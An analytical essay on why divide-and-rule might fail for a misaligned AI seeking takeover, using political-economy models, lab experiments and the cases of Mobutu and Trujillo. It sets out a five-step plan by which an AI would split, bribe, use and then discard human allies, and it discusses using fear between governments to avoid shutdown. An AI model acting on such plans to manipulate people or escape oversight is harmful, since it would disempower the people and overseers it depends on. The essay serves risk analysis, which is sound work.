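# Why divide-and-rule strategies might fail for a misaligned AI

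## What divide and rule means, and why a misaligned AI might need people

Divide and rule, in Latin *divide et impera*, means gaining or keeping power by stopping opponents from acting together, usually by rewarding some and punishing others. Julius Caesar conquered Gaul this way in the 50s BC. The Gallic tribes shared a language but constantly raided one another, and Caesar allied with some and intimidated others so that he faced one enemy at a time. Many tribes supplied his army with grain or troops. When they finally elected a common leader, Vercingetorix, to drive the Romans out, Caesar's legions beat him at Alesia.

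A powerful AI with goals of its own might try something similar on humanity, setting people against each other and working through those it had won over. A model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) can be used to calculate the gain from dividing opponents. It treats a conflict as a front that moves one place with each battle until one side has no ground left. The paper is about workers resisting companies that automate their jobs, not an AI dividing humanity, but the same calculation applies to any common threat. Suppose a threat is s times as strong as all its opponents together, the opponents split into m equal parts, and the odds in each battle equal the relative strength of the forces that meet. The opponents then win with probability (1 − (sm)^m) / (1 − (sm)^(m+1)). Against a threat twice their strength, united opponents win one time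 in three. Split in two, they win about 24% of the time, and split in four, 12.5%.

Divide and rule covers several mechanisms, which *Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009) sorts using two standard games. In a Stag Hunt, everyone does best if all join the hunt, but a hunter who doubts the others is safer chasing a hare alone. In a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, each player gains today by betraying the other, but betrayal leaves both worse off over time. Someone who wants to keep the players from cooperating can make them doubt each other in the Stag Hunt, or tempt them with the immediate gain from betrayal in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

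### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a harmless example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which was at the end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only while the coin was at the end of the level.

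Researchers use "misaligned" in several senses, which *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates. The sense relevant to a struggle for power is the one the paper labels "takeover avoidance", in which a system is misaligned if it optimises for undesirable effects in the real world. A system can meet this definition without malice or awareness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

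Takeover means an AI gaining power over human affairs that people can no longer take back. An AI that empties a company's bank account does serious damage, but courts and engineers can repair most of it. If an AI controls the electricity grid, the weapons and its own off switch, nobody can repair the damage. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales gives two reasons why an AI might want power over people: it could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk. But divide and rule would serve both motives rather well, because the people the AI won over would supply labour and their conflict with everyone else would keep the others from shutting it down.

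### Helpers, promises, incumbents and usurpers

An intermediary is a person who acts for the AI. Intermediaries who know whom they serve and why are knowing, and all others are unwitting. A courier who knows that software booked the job, but not what the parcel is for, is therefore unwitting. Innocent examples of both kinds already exist. An AI agent called Luna has run a gift shop in San Francisco since April 2026, in an experiment by the company Andon Labs. Its three employees, described in Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, know that their boss is an AI with orders to make a profit. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* describes restaurant staff who were closer to unwitting. One user's AI assistant reportedly called more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients, and whoever answered became part of a survey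 they had never agreed to join. Intermediaries defect when they stop serving the AI or turn against it, and leak when they reveal the plan, on purpose or by accident.

The AI has to offer these people something, and they have to believe the offer. A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Escrow is an everyday example. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for errands. A client there can lodge the fee with a third party, who releases it once the worker has met the agreed conditions, such as sending a photo of the finished job. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde* explains that this lowers the worker's risk of going unpaid. It is much harder to think of a third party who could hold a share of political power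 in escrow until after a takeover.

An incumbent already holds power and can reward supporters now, but a usurper is still seeking power and has to rely mostly on promises. For example, a president who wants to split the opposition can give one of its leaders a ministry today, while an exiled general can only promise to do so if he wins.

The economist Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, makes the price of bad odds exact. In his model a leader needs captains to fight for him. Each captain bears a cost c in every battle and draws an income only while the leader rules. Challengers arrive at an average rate λ, and captains discount future pay at a rate δ. If the leader wins each battle with probability p, the smallest income for which a captain will fight is

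c(δ + λ) / p.

A leader who expects to win one battle in ten must therefore promise each captain nine times as much as a leader who expects to win nine in ten. This assumes that the captain believes the promise. A ruler who has beaten all rivals may be able to enjoy power without the people who won it for him, and Myerson regards the temptation to withhold their promised rewards as a central problem of politics.

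Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, trace a further advantage of incumbents to the make-up of their support. A leader stays in office with the backing of a winning coalition, the smallest group whose support is enough, drawn from a larger pool of people who have some say in choosing leaders. A challenger can promise current members a place in the next coalition but might replace them after winning, and the fear of exclusion keeps them loyal to the incumbent.

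A misaligned AI seeking to take over would normally start as a usurper. It might have some money, earned or stolen (Bengio and colleagues mention break-ins to cryptocurrency wallets), which it could use to pay people immediately for errands. A general or a minister would also want a secure place in whatever order came afterwards, and the AI could not provide that in advance. An AI that already ran much of a country's administration or economy would have real favours to distribute and would be more like an incumbent. But the record of established rulers who split their opponents is only a partial guide to how an AI without that power would fare.

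### What people can supply

Bengio and colleagues argue that until robots are as dexterous and common as people, a rogue AI would have to rely on humans to act in the physical world. It would depend in particular on human industry for energy and hardware. People maintain the buildings that house its chips and repair the grid that powers them, so an AI that turned on everyone too early would cut off its own supply of both.

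Besides needing people for manual work, an AI faces legal barriers that slow it down but don't necessarily stop it. Luna interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, but the staff are formally employees of Andon Labs. When Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late to 17 of 23 shifts, people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Andon Labs also has an AI agent running a café in Stockholm. Almost every contract or approach to the authorities there requires BankID, a digital identity tied to a Swedish personal number. The agent could not issue itself one, but Swedish newspapers reported that it found ways round the rule, according to Ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*.

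A misaligned AI might also need people to let it into buildings. One of Luna's employees unlocks the shop every morning and told reporters that an AI boss with no humans would not work. Data centres, laboratories and electrical substations have better locks than a shop, so the people who hold the keys are more valuable to an AI trying to get in.

Public legitimacy is harder to define. Officials, banks and soldiers act on instructions from someone whose office they recognise, and an AI holds no such office. Edward Coke, the seventeenth-century English jurist, denounced the maxim of divide and rule because he held that authority rests on the consent of subjects. An AI that holds no office might work through someone who does. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strict hierarchy an AI need only influence the leaders, who influence everyone below them, and that a dictator might serve an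 AI's goals in exchange for technological or political advantages. A dictator also brings soldiers. In Myerson's model, soldiers decide who rules, because a leader's chance of victory depends on how many captains, each with a unit, turn up to fight.

By late 2026, about five million industrial robots were working in factories worldwide, but most humanoid robots, which could use doors and tools made for people, were still prototypes, on trial or in very limited production, according to Lider's *Pet milijuna robota već radi, humanoidi još na čekanju*. At one Chinese plant, humanoids took 35 to 40 seconds to do a loading job that takes a skilled worker about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Samsung, however, was planning to automate its factories fully or almost fully by 2030, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). AI agents had made human help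 easier to get but had not made it unnecessary. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles, though it is unclear from that figure how many of these people have ever earned anything.

The dependence may not last, and its end would matter for more than takeover. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes an argument that economies, states and cultures have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation. Bales argues that a weak AI could not gain control over people, while a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from their anger. He calls the range between these the Goldilocks zone, where an AI can dominate people and still benefits from doing so. An AI with uneven abilities might also fall in this zone, for example if it were superb at hacking and persuasion but unable to do physical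 work.

Divide and rule through human allies requires an AI that can control people on a large scale but still needs them. Bales leaves open whether such an AI could exist. Perhaps any system with that much control would no longer need people. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, comes close to that position. It suggests that a superintelligent AI might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory, and that companies might voluntarily put AIs in charge of fleets of robots. Two assistants can still talk, but an AI could choose and watch two people far more carefully than two thousand. So every objection about unreliable allies is weaker if the plan needs fewer of them.

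### The strategy in five steps

Bengio and colleagues outline a rogue AI's path in three broad stages: it plans and gathers resources, gains influence through manipulation, bribery and hacking, and finally disempowers humanity. Divide and rule is one way to get from influence to control. A government might, for example, have a defence ministry that wants AI to run military supplies and an interior ministry that wants to forbid it.

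1. The AI finds a division. Bhatt notes that even an ordinary assistant with access to someone's email may infer who knows what and who is likely to comply, and a quarrel between ministries would be plain from the correspondence.
2. It wins over one side. Here the defence ministry is the target, meaning the group that the strategy tries to keep from joining the opposition. The AI offers it better plans, embarrassing facts about its rival and victory in the next budget.
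3. It acts through that side. Defence officials sign the contracts, open the data centres and give the orders, all in their own names.
4. It weakens the other side. The interior ministry loses staff and information, and eventually the authority to object.
5. It dispenses with the helpers. Once machines can do what the defence officials did, the AI has no more reason to keep its bargain with them.

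Bengio and colleagues think any deal between people and a self-preserving AI would probably hold only until the AI had the capabilities it needed for a takeover. This makes the AI's earlier steps harder, because an official who foresees the deal ending has good reason to stop cooperating while the AI still needs their signature.

### Four objections, and what counts as failure

The people who act for the AI may defect or leak. Nobody can hold the AI to its promises once it has won, so the people it most needs have little reason to accept them. A coalition built on lies is liable to break up when its members compare what they were told. Usurpers known for dividing their enemies, such as the Spanish conquistadors, had armed men of their own as well as allies.

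The strategy fails if people discover the plan in time to stop it, if the helpers desert while the AI still needs them, if an ally ends up in charge instead of the AI, or if the risk of any of these deters the AI from trying. Losing one helper doesn't count as failure if the AI can quickly hire another. The strategy can also fail in ways that harm everyone else. For example, a defence minister could use the AI to crush the interior ministry, keep the AI under control, and become a dictator.

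Deterrence would be the least harmful of these outcomes, and Bales gives some reason to hope for it. People would plausibly retaliate against an AI that used force, with the help of whatever AI systems they still controlled and perhaps in alliance with rival AIs, so the AI might do better by trading with them peacefully. The AI might also hold back from a plot that is likely to leak. But Bengio and colleagues describe how an AI that knows its developers are about to shut it down or replace it may act even without being certain of success, because it would lose everything by waiting.

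## The bribe that keeps opponents apart, and the conditions it needs

Mobutu Sese Seko ruled Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, for 32 years, and Rafael Trujillo controlled the Dominican Republic for 31. Both men grew enormously rich at their countries' expense, and neither had much support outside a small circle. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, tried to explain why the people whom such rulers robbed did not join forces to remove them. In their model, each group stays quiet because it expects the ruler to buy off the other. An AI could try to keep its opponents apart in the same way, and the model lets us estimate roughly what that would cost.

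### The game, move by move

The country has two groups of producers, here called the farmers and the weavers. The ruler can tax each group at a different rate and can give money to one and not the other. He may also have income from natural resources and foreign aid. Neither group can remove him on its own. If both agree to remove him, a democracy permanently replaces him, and the groups pay no tax and split the resource income equally. The aid then stops, for example because the donors were paying for the ruler's foreign policy.

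Each period has up to four moves.

1. The ruler announces a tax rate for each group, and perhaps a payment.
2. Either group can propose removing him. If neither does, his announced policy takes effect and the period ends.
3. Suppose the farmers propose it. The ruler can now withdraw his announcement and make the weavers a counteroffer. The best he can do is to stop taxing them, tax the farmers at the most profitable rate, and give the weavers everything he collects plus the aid and resource income. He keeps nothing for himself that period.
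4. The weavers decide. If they side with the farmers, the ruler falls. If they refuse, he stays and the counteroffer takes effect, but in the next period he goes back to taxing both groups as before.

The weavers are the pivotal group, whose choice decides whether the challenge succeeds. They know the favour will last only one period, but they will take it if one very good period followed by heavy taxes is worth more to them than democracy. If the farmers can see that the weavers would accept, they have no reason to propose a challenge. The weavers don't propose one either, for the same reason. So the ruler taxes both groups at the rate that raises the most money and never has to pay the bribe. Economists call such an offer "off the equilibrium path" because it is never made, although both groups act as they do because they expect it.

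In the model, the strategy works with little punishment. Farmers who already pay the tax rate most profitable for the ruler are no worse off after a failed challenge, but Acemoglu and colleagues point out that he could give them a reason to keep quiet by offering a token payment to any group that does. Punishment matters only where he has had to set taxes below that rate, because he can then raise them on the group that challenged him.

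### What the bribe has to be worth

Whether the weavers accept depends on how much they care about the future. The discount factor, β, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next period is worth compared with the same payoff now. Let D be what the weavers get each period in a democracy, S what they get in an ordinary period under the ruler, and B what they get in the period when he bribes them. They accept if

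B + βS / (1 − β) ≥ D / (1 − β),

which rearranges to

β ≤ (B − D) / (B − S).

Suppose there is no resource income, one unit of work produces one unit of output, and people work 1% less when their take-home pay per unit falls by 1% (an elasticity of 1). An untaxed group then produces 1 and has an effort cost of 0.5, so D = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The most profitable tax rate is 50%. A group that pays it works half as much, produces 0.5 and keeps 0.25 after tax. Its effort cost is 0.125, so S = 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. To bribe the weavers, the ruler lets them work untaxed, which is worth 0.5 to them, and gives them the 0.25 he collects from the farmers. If he also has an amount F of foreign aid, B = 0.75 + F.

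Without aid, the bribe works if β is at most 0.25/0.625, or 0.4. With aid of F = 1, the limit rises to 1.25/1.625, or about 0.77, but that much aid equals everything the two groups produce under the ruler. Aid worth a tenth of that output raises the limit only to 0.48.

These limits come from the inequality Acemoglu and colleagues use to compare the two streams of payoffs. The simplified condition they print afterwards gives 0.5 and 0.83 instead, because it omits a term. Leaving out the term is equivalent to assuming that each group gets 0.25 per period under the ruler, when the model's utility formula gives 0.125. The mistake appears in both Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier's 2003 working paper and the published article, and Acemoglu repeated it in his lecture slides, *Political Agency Gone Wrong* (2022). It makes the ruler look somewhat safer than he is but doesn't change the logic.

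If β is above the limit, the ruler stays in power by announcing lower taxes, which make life under him more bearable and the bribe easier to accept. With no aid and a β of 0.6, he can charge about 18% instead of 50%. With a β of 0.9, which means people are very patient, he can charge only about 3%.

Acemoglu and colleagues note that a period can be longer than a year, so a discount factor (β) of 0.4 implies less impatience than it seems to. If people value next year's income at 95% of this year's, a β of 0.4 corresponds to a period of about 18 years, and a β of 0.77 to about five. But one bribe then has to last that long, which gives the weavers time to doubt that the ruler will keep paying. The model leaves out this doubt. The weavers answer before the period's taxes and payments go through, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the ruler then does what he offered. So the bribe requires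 little trust only if the period is short, in which case people must be very short-sighted.

Short-sighted people may be easier to find among leaders than among whole populations. A union leader who expects to retire in two years may care far less than the members about what happens in ten years. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this when they write of short-sighted groups "or their political representatives", but they model each group as one person.

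### Where the tactic breaks

The same comparison shows how much each of the ruler's advantages helps him. The table gives the highest β at which the threat of a bribe lets him tax everyone at 50%.

| Change to the example | Without aid | With F = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Both groups produce twice as much at any tax rate | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| The ruler also has resource income of 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
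| The weavers, who decide, are 50% more productive than the farmers | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| The ruler has to treat both groups alike | never works | 0.57 |
| The ruler cannot make a counteroffer | never works | never works |

Money helps a ruler most if it disappears when he loses power. Foreign aid does so by assumption, and enough of it can push the limit close to 1. Natural resources remain for the democracy to share, so the weavers give up a share of them when they take the bribe, and oil alone cannot raise the limit above 0.5. If a ruler already has plenty of aid, resource income makes divide-and-rule harder. For an AI, profits that only it could earn would work like aid, while stolen money that its opponents could recover would work more like oil.

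Poverty helps the ruler for a related reason. When people are poor, they have less to gain from getting rid of him, so he needs less outside money to bribe them.

A strong group is expensive to buy. The ruler's most dangerous moment comes when the weaker group proposes his removal and the stronger one gets to decide. The stronger group has more to gain from democracy, and taxing the weaker one raises little to bribe it with. If he can't afford the price, he has to cut taxes for the strong group, though he may be able to go on taxing the weak one at the full rate. (The paper's abstract lists inequality between groups among the things that favour kleptocracy, but the derivation shows the reverse.)

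This result depends on the order of the moves. If the ruler could wait until both groups had agreed and then bribe whichever was cheaper, he would choose the weaker one, and the limit without aid would rise from 0.23 to 0.60. Acemoglu and colleagues think their order is more plausible. An AI already talking privately to thousands of people might be closer to the alternative, since it could at any time approach the coalition member who was cheapest to bribe.

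The ruler also has to be able to favour one group over another. Ghana's government taxed cocoa growers heavily but subsidised their seeds and fertiliser, so that officials could withhold the subsidies from anyone who caused trouble. If a constitution or a court forces the ruler to treat everyone alike, he can't tax the farmers to pay the weavers. Without aid, he can then offer at most one period as good as democracy before heavy taxes return, and nobody would accept that.

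He also needs time to respond. If he learns of the challenge only after it has succeeded, the weavers compare the 0.125 per period they get under him with the 0.5 they would get without him. To guard against a surprise, he would have to give them at least 0.5 in every period, and without outside money that would leave him nothing to steal.

The farmers are also restricted, because they can offer the weavers democracy but can't add a payment of their own. Without aid, the two groups together get 1 per period in a democracy. Under the ruler, they get 0.875 in the period of the bribe and 0.25 in every period after it. The farmers could therefore always outbid him if they could make the weavers a binding offer. Experiments in which opponents can talk to each other could help show how well real opponents make and keep such agreements.

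### Mobutu and Trujillo

Mobutu, who took power in a coup in 1965, made sure he could reward or punish anyone who mattered. Acemoglu and colleagues follow the career of Nguza Karl-i-Bond, who began as an opponent of Mobutu and became foreign minister in the 1970s. In 1977 he was sentenced to death for treason. Two years later Mobutu released him and made him prime minister. By 1981 Karl-i-Bond was in exile, where he published a book attacking the regime, and by 1985 he was Mobutu's ambassador to the United States. Others had similar reversals. During the regime's first decade, 29 of its 212 leaders went directly from their posts to prison, and few of those Mobutu jailed stayed there long.

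The Congo also met most of the model's conditions. It was poor, so Mobutu could buy support cheaply. It had about 200 ethnic groups, which he could reward or punish separately, and no group or class strong enough to stand up to him. It had 15% of the world's copper and received a great deal of foreign aid. Mobutu kept his own army weak because he couldn't be sure of its loyalty, and called in foreign troops when he needed an effective force.

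Most of this outside support stopped when the Cold War ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Legacy of Guile, Greed and Graft*, and the United States cut its aid to push Mobutu towards democracy. Under the model, this should have made it harder for him to stay in power, and he did legalise opposition parties. But he played hundreds of them off against each other, and many were fronts for his own side, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bungle in the Jungle*. Zaire had seven prime ministers over seven years. So divide and rule continued after most of the foreign money had stopped. McNulty (1999), in *The collapse of Zaire*, attributes the regime's fall in 1996–97 to an unprecedented combination of domestic, regional and international interests, which makes it hard to say how much the loss of aid contributed.

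Trujillo, who had used his command of the army to help overthrow the government in 1930, was more methodical. Members of his congress had to sign resignations when they took office, and he could put these into effect whenever he liked. Between 1942 and 1947, there were 139 resignations from a lower house of 42 deputies. Peasants who wanted land needed a certificate of good conduct from a local official. If a businessman opposed Trujillo, a bank might call in his loans, or workmen might tear up the street outside his shop.

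The Dominican Republic fits the model less well than the Congo. It had no great mineral wealth, and Trujillo received little aid. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute his success to the country's poverty and its lack of an organised elite, since the big landowners had fled during a Haitian occupation in the nineteenth century. Trujillo also murdered and tortured many opponents, so it's difficult to tell how much of the obedience came from favours rather than terror.

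Trujillo's fall shows how much a ruler depends on having time to respond. An early plot failed because a man the conspirators had approached told one of them, "Trujillo made me, and I am a Trujillo man", according to Time's *Rocky's Probe*. Favours are meant to secure this kind of loyalty. But in 1961 a small group ambushed Trujillo and killed him. The conspiracy's leaders included his own secretary of state for the armed forces, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. An ambush doesn't need a second group's consent, and this one left Trujillo no chance to make anyone a better offer.

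Botswana and Mauritius, the contrast cases, both became stable democracies and avoided the most damaging policies. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that each had a group too rich and powerful to buy off: cattle owners in Botswana and sugar planters in Mauritius. They chose all four countries as illustrations, so the cases show that the mechanism is plausible but not how often it operates.

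The model also fits the cases imperfectly, because its ruler never pays the bribe, whereas Mobutu and Trujillo constantly handed out favours and punishments. Acemoglu and colleagues conjecture that a version with uncertainty would include some punishment, and there is good evidence that real rulers have to keep paying. In *How Is Power Shared In Africa?*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi (2013) identified the ethnic background of more than 90% of the cabinet ministers in 15 African countries, including the Congo, between independence and 2004. For every ten percentage points more of the population a group made up, it held nearly eight points more of the cabinet posts. Leaders favoured their own group, but they rarely left out a large minority.

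Francois and colleagues argue that leaders share posts with outsiders to prevent revolutions and have to reward insiders well to prevent coups. These favours can be dangerous, because a minister with a budget and followers may become a rival. In *The Dictator's Inner Circle*, Francois, Rainer and Trebbi found that an African minister's risk of dismissal rises at first and drops once the minister is entrenched, which they link to leaders' fear of being overthrown from within. Keeping opponents apart therefore seems to require continuous, large-scale patronage rather than a single threat.

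### What an AI without a state could copy

An incumbent can make the bribe attractive because he already controls the state. In the worked example without aid, the bribe raises the weavers' payoff from 0.125 to 0.75. Of this gain, 0.375 comes from lifting their own taxes and 0.25 from taxing the farmers. A usurper has no taxes to lift and can't tax one group to pay another.

The same numbers can be used to estimate roughly what a usurper would have to pay. Suppose an AI wants the weavers to stand aside while it takes over, and they know it will tax them at 50% once it has won. They now get 0.5 per period in a democracy. The AI would have to pay them at least 0.375β/(1 − β) in advance. If β is 0.4, that is 0.25, which a moderately rich AI might be able to afford. If β is 0.9, it is almost 3.4, about 1.7 times what both groups together produce in a period of democracy. With the same β, the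 payment rises to 4.5 if the weavers expect to get nothing after the takeover.

An AI with less money would have to promise the rest, and a usurper's promises are hard to believe. An AI could also hide what it was asking the weavers to do. A weaver who thinks the job is ordinary consulting will charge an ordinary fee, so this arithmetic applies only to bribing people who understand the deal.

The ruler in the model also has an advantage because he stays in power unless both groups act against him, so he needs to bribe only one of them. If either group could remove him alone, he would have to keep both as well off as they would be without him, and in the example without aid he could take nothing. An AI at an early stage would often be in a worse position than the ruler, because the company running it could switch it off without asking anybody. Bribing the company's rivals would not prevent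 that. But if copies of the AI were running in many companies and countries, and shutting it down took an agreement among them, the AI would have the ruler's advantage and could concentrate on keeping one important party out of the agreement.

A ruler might spend less by keeping opponents apart with fear than with bribes. Acemoglu's slides also set out a model by the economist Padró i Miquel, in which a leader depends on the support of his own ethnic group and exploits it anyway. Its members could throw him out, but they put up with him because the other group might seize power in the confusion and treat them even worse. Patience is one of the main protections against the bribe, but here it helps the ruler, because people who care more about the future have more to lose from long years under the other group.

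An AI could try to exploit a fear of this kind where it already existed, for example by persuading each of two hostile governments that switching off its own AI system would hand victory to the other. The leader in Padró i Miquel's model also controls the state already, but fear requires less money than a bribe, and rivalry between governments is easy to find. The fear protects the leader only if his group risks losing power while it replaces him. A government that depends on an AI could avoid the equivalent risk by having a second system ready to take over the same work on the same day.

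## Opponents who can talk to each other

In the bribery model, the weavers decided after the farmers had proposed removing the ruler. Often, though, people who might resist have to act at the same time, without knowing what the others will do. The political scientist Barry Weingast built a theory of government around this difficulty. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (1995), he argued that markets thrive only where something limits the state's ability to confiscate wealth. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), he treated the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. In this model, a ruler robs one group and shares the proceeds with another, and the abuse fails only if both groups resist. Each group loses something by resisting, whether or not it works, so neither will resist unless it expects the other to join in.

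### The game in numbers

The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied this problem with a laboratory game in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). Each group has a leader and two responders. If the leader leaves the responders alone, the leader gets 6 and they get 8 each. If the leader robs one of them, the victim loses 6, of which 3 is wasted and 3 goes to the leader. The leader then passes 1 of that 3 to the other responder, the beneficiary. The two responders choose simultaneously whether to resist, which costs 1 for each who does.

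| After the leader robs one responder | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Joint resistance makes the victim 5 better off and the beneficiary 2 worse off. The victim could afford to pay for the beneficiary's help but, like the farmers, has no way to make the payment. So a beneficiary who cares only about money won't resist, and a victim who knows this won't either.

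The leader can also rob both responders, which yields 12 if it works. But then both would gain from resisting together, and they need only enough confidence in each other to try. In the first ten rounds of the experiment, responders successfully resisted 69% of these attempts. After those rounds, 95.5% of all abuse was divide-and-rule.

If the same people play repeatedly, Weingast showed that they can protect each other. Suppose everyone expects that once a responder has let any abuse pass, the leader will rob both of them forever. A beneficiary who keeps quiet then gets 9 now and 2 in every later round. One who resists gets 7 now and 8 in every later round. With a discount factor of β, resisting pays if

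7 + 8β / (1 − β) ≥ 9 + 2β / (1 − β),

which means that β must be at least 0.25. Even rather impatient people could meet that condition, and a leader who expected them to resist would never try anything.

Cason and Mui pointed out that repetition also helps the leader. Suppose the leader robs Anna and gives Ben a share, and Ben resists. In the next round the leader can rob Ben and give Anna a share. If Anna turns out to care only about money, Ben will be the victim from then on. Even if Ben would gladly give up 2 to stop the leader, he might keep quiet because he doesn't know whether Anna cares only about money.

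### What the students did

The experiments involved 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. The instructions used neutral language and did not mention victims or resistance. Some students changed groups at random every round, which is close to playing with strangers once. Others stayed together for eight rounds, for 50 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of the versions, after seeing the leader's choice, the responders could send each other one signal saying whether they intended to resist. The signals were not binding, and the leader could not see them.

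The table gives the results from round 21 onwards. "Defeated" means the share of divide-and-rule attempts that both responders resisted.

| How long groups lasted | Abuse, no messages | Abuse, messages | Defeated, no messages | Defeated, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Until the die came up 8 | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
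| 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

The one-round results come from an earlier study, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007). In that study, messages raised the share of cases with no abuse from 7% to between 25% and 37%, depending on whether the responders sent them before or after the leader's choice. When groups played repeatedly without messages, leaders still robbed someone in at least two rounds out of three, and only groups that played 50 rounds did clearly better than strangers.

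Promises to resist make a difference even though nobody has to keep them. A beneficiary who wants the money gains nothing by promising to resist, while one who wants to stop the leader needs the victim to know it, so the victim learns something from the beneficiary's message. Across the four versions with messages, leaders robbed a single responder 2,312 times. When only the victim promised to resist, both responders resisted in 25 of 1,107 cases, or about 2%. When both promised, both resisted 59% of the time.

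Those students could send only a yes or a no. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui let responders write whatever they liked, and successful joint resistance rose from 15% with more restricted messages to 58%. The gain came mainly from writing freely rather than from having several chances to state an intention. *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) found a similar effect in a different game, where people could produce wealth, protect it or steal it from each other. Most participants put far less effort into theft when they could send free-form messages.

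An AI trying to divide its opponents would often face ministries and companies, which might behave differently from individuals. Cason and Mui tested this in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015) by having groups make the decisions that individuals had made before. Groups had the same rates of abuse and resistance as individuals, and communication again helped deter the leader.

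### How leaders fought back

Leaders did punish beneficiaries who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at the eight-round games in which the leader robbed someone in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then made that person the victim. In another 13, both responders resisted in the first round and the leader earned nothing, but the leader still targeted the former beneficiary in 10 of them. These counts exclude leaders who gave up early. Resistance could still be worth the risk. In 26 of the 30 games in which the leader tried to divide the responders but eventually left them alone, a beneficiary had resisted.

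How much responders benefit from talking depends partly on whether the leader can read their messages. In a version of the 2007 experiment where leaders could read them, they used the messages to pick victims, and responders wrote different things when they knew the leader was reading.

To test how much the fear of punishment mattered, Cason and Mui hid the responders' identities in some of the eight-round groups by shuffling their labels every round, so a leader who met resistance could not tell which responder to punish. Beneficiaries then resisted 30.2% of the time instead of 12.8%, and the share of attempts that both responders resisted rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. These responders could not send messages, yet they resisted together more often than the eight-round groups that could (16.0%), so hiding who resists may matter as much as letting people talk.

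Cason and Mui concluded that leaders have good reason to make their subordinates' conversations visible. Their example was a Chinese rule requiring microblog users to register under their real names. They also thought that a leader might fear even a club with no political purpose, because its members learn which of them would stand up for someone else.

### Why people facing a common threat stay apart

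The students knew who was robbing whom, but people who share a threat often fail to recognise it or act on it together. Park and Tegmark, whose battle model shows how much disunity can harm a group, also asked why this happens. Their adversary is again the AI industry, not a rogue AI. Its opponents are people whose work AI has already replaced, such as some illustrators, and people whose work it may replace later. The industry gains if the second group leaves the first to fight alone.

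In the model, an opposition split into m₀ parts can merge into a smaller number, m₁, but only if every member agrees. Each member then pays a cost c now. If their side wins, each receives a benefit b in every later period, discounted at a rate r. With q(m) as the chance that an opposition in m parts wins, a member agrees to unite if

[b / (eʳ − 1)] × [q(m₁) − q(m₀)] ≥ c.

When two equal groups face a united threat twice as strong as both combined, merging raises their chance of winning from about 24% to 33%. For uniting to be worthwhile, the future benefits of victory must be at least 10.5 times its cost. A benefit per period of just over half the cost is enough if r is 0.05, but it must be almost seven times the cost if r is 0.5.

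Park and Tegmark derive five weaknesses from this condition. Myopic members care too little about the future, so their r is high. Naive members underestimate what they would lose if the other side won. Collaborationists expect to gain from its victory, so their b is negative and uniting is never worthwhile for them. Defeatists think the threat is too strong for unity to help. In the example, someone who believed the threat was 20 times as strong as its opponents would expect uniting to add only about two percentage points to their chances. Complacent members think the threat is too weak to require unity. Someone who believed it was half as strong as its opponents would see no gain from uniting, because their chance of winning would be two in three either way.

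Park and Tegmark support their model with examples. In 2022 many digital artists dismissed image generators as overhyped and decided to wait, but within a year the software had improved so much that they lost some of their income to it. An older example is Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering charity created by packaging companies and associates such as Coca-Cola. Its advertisements blamed litter on individuals. According to Park and Tegmark, this split environmentalists who wanted to clean up immediately from those who wanted less packaging to be produced. They also collected remarks by AI executives that could encourage each weakness, but they accept that these don't prove any intention to divide people. The examples fit the model, but Park and Tegmark chose them to illustrate it, and other explanations could fit as well.

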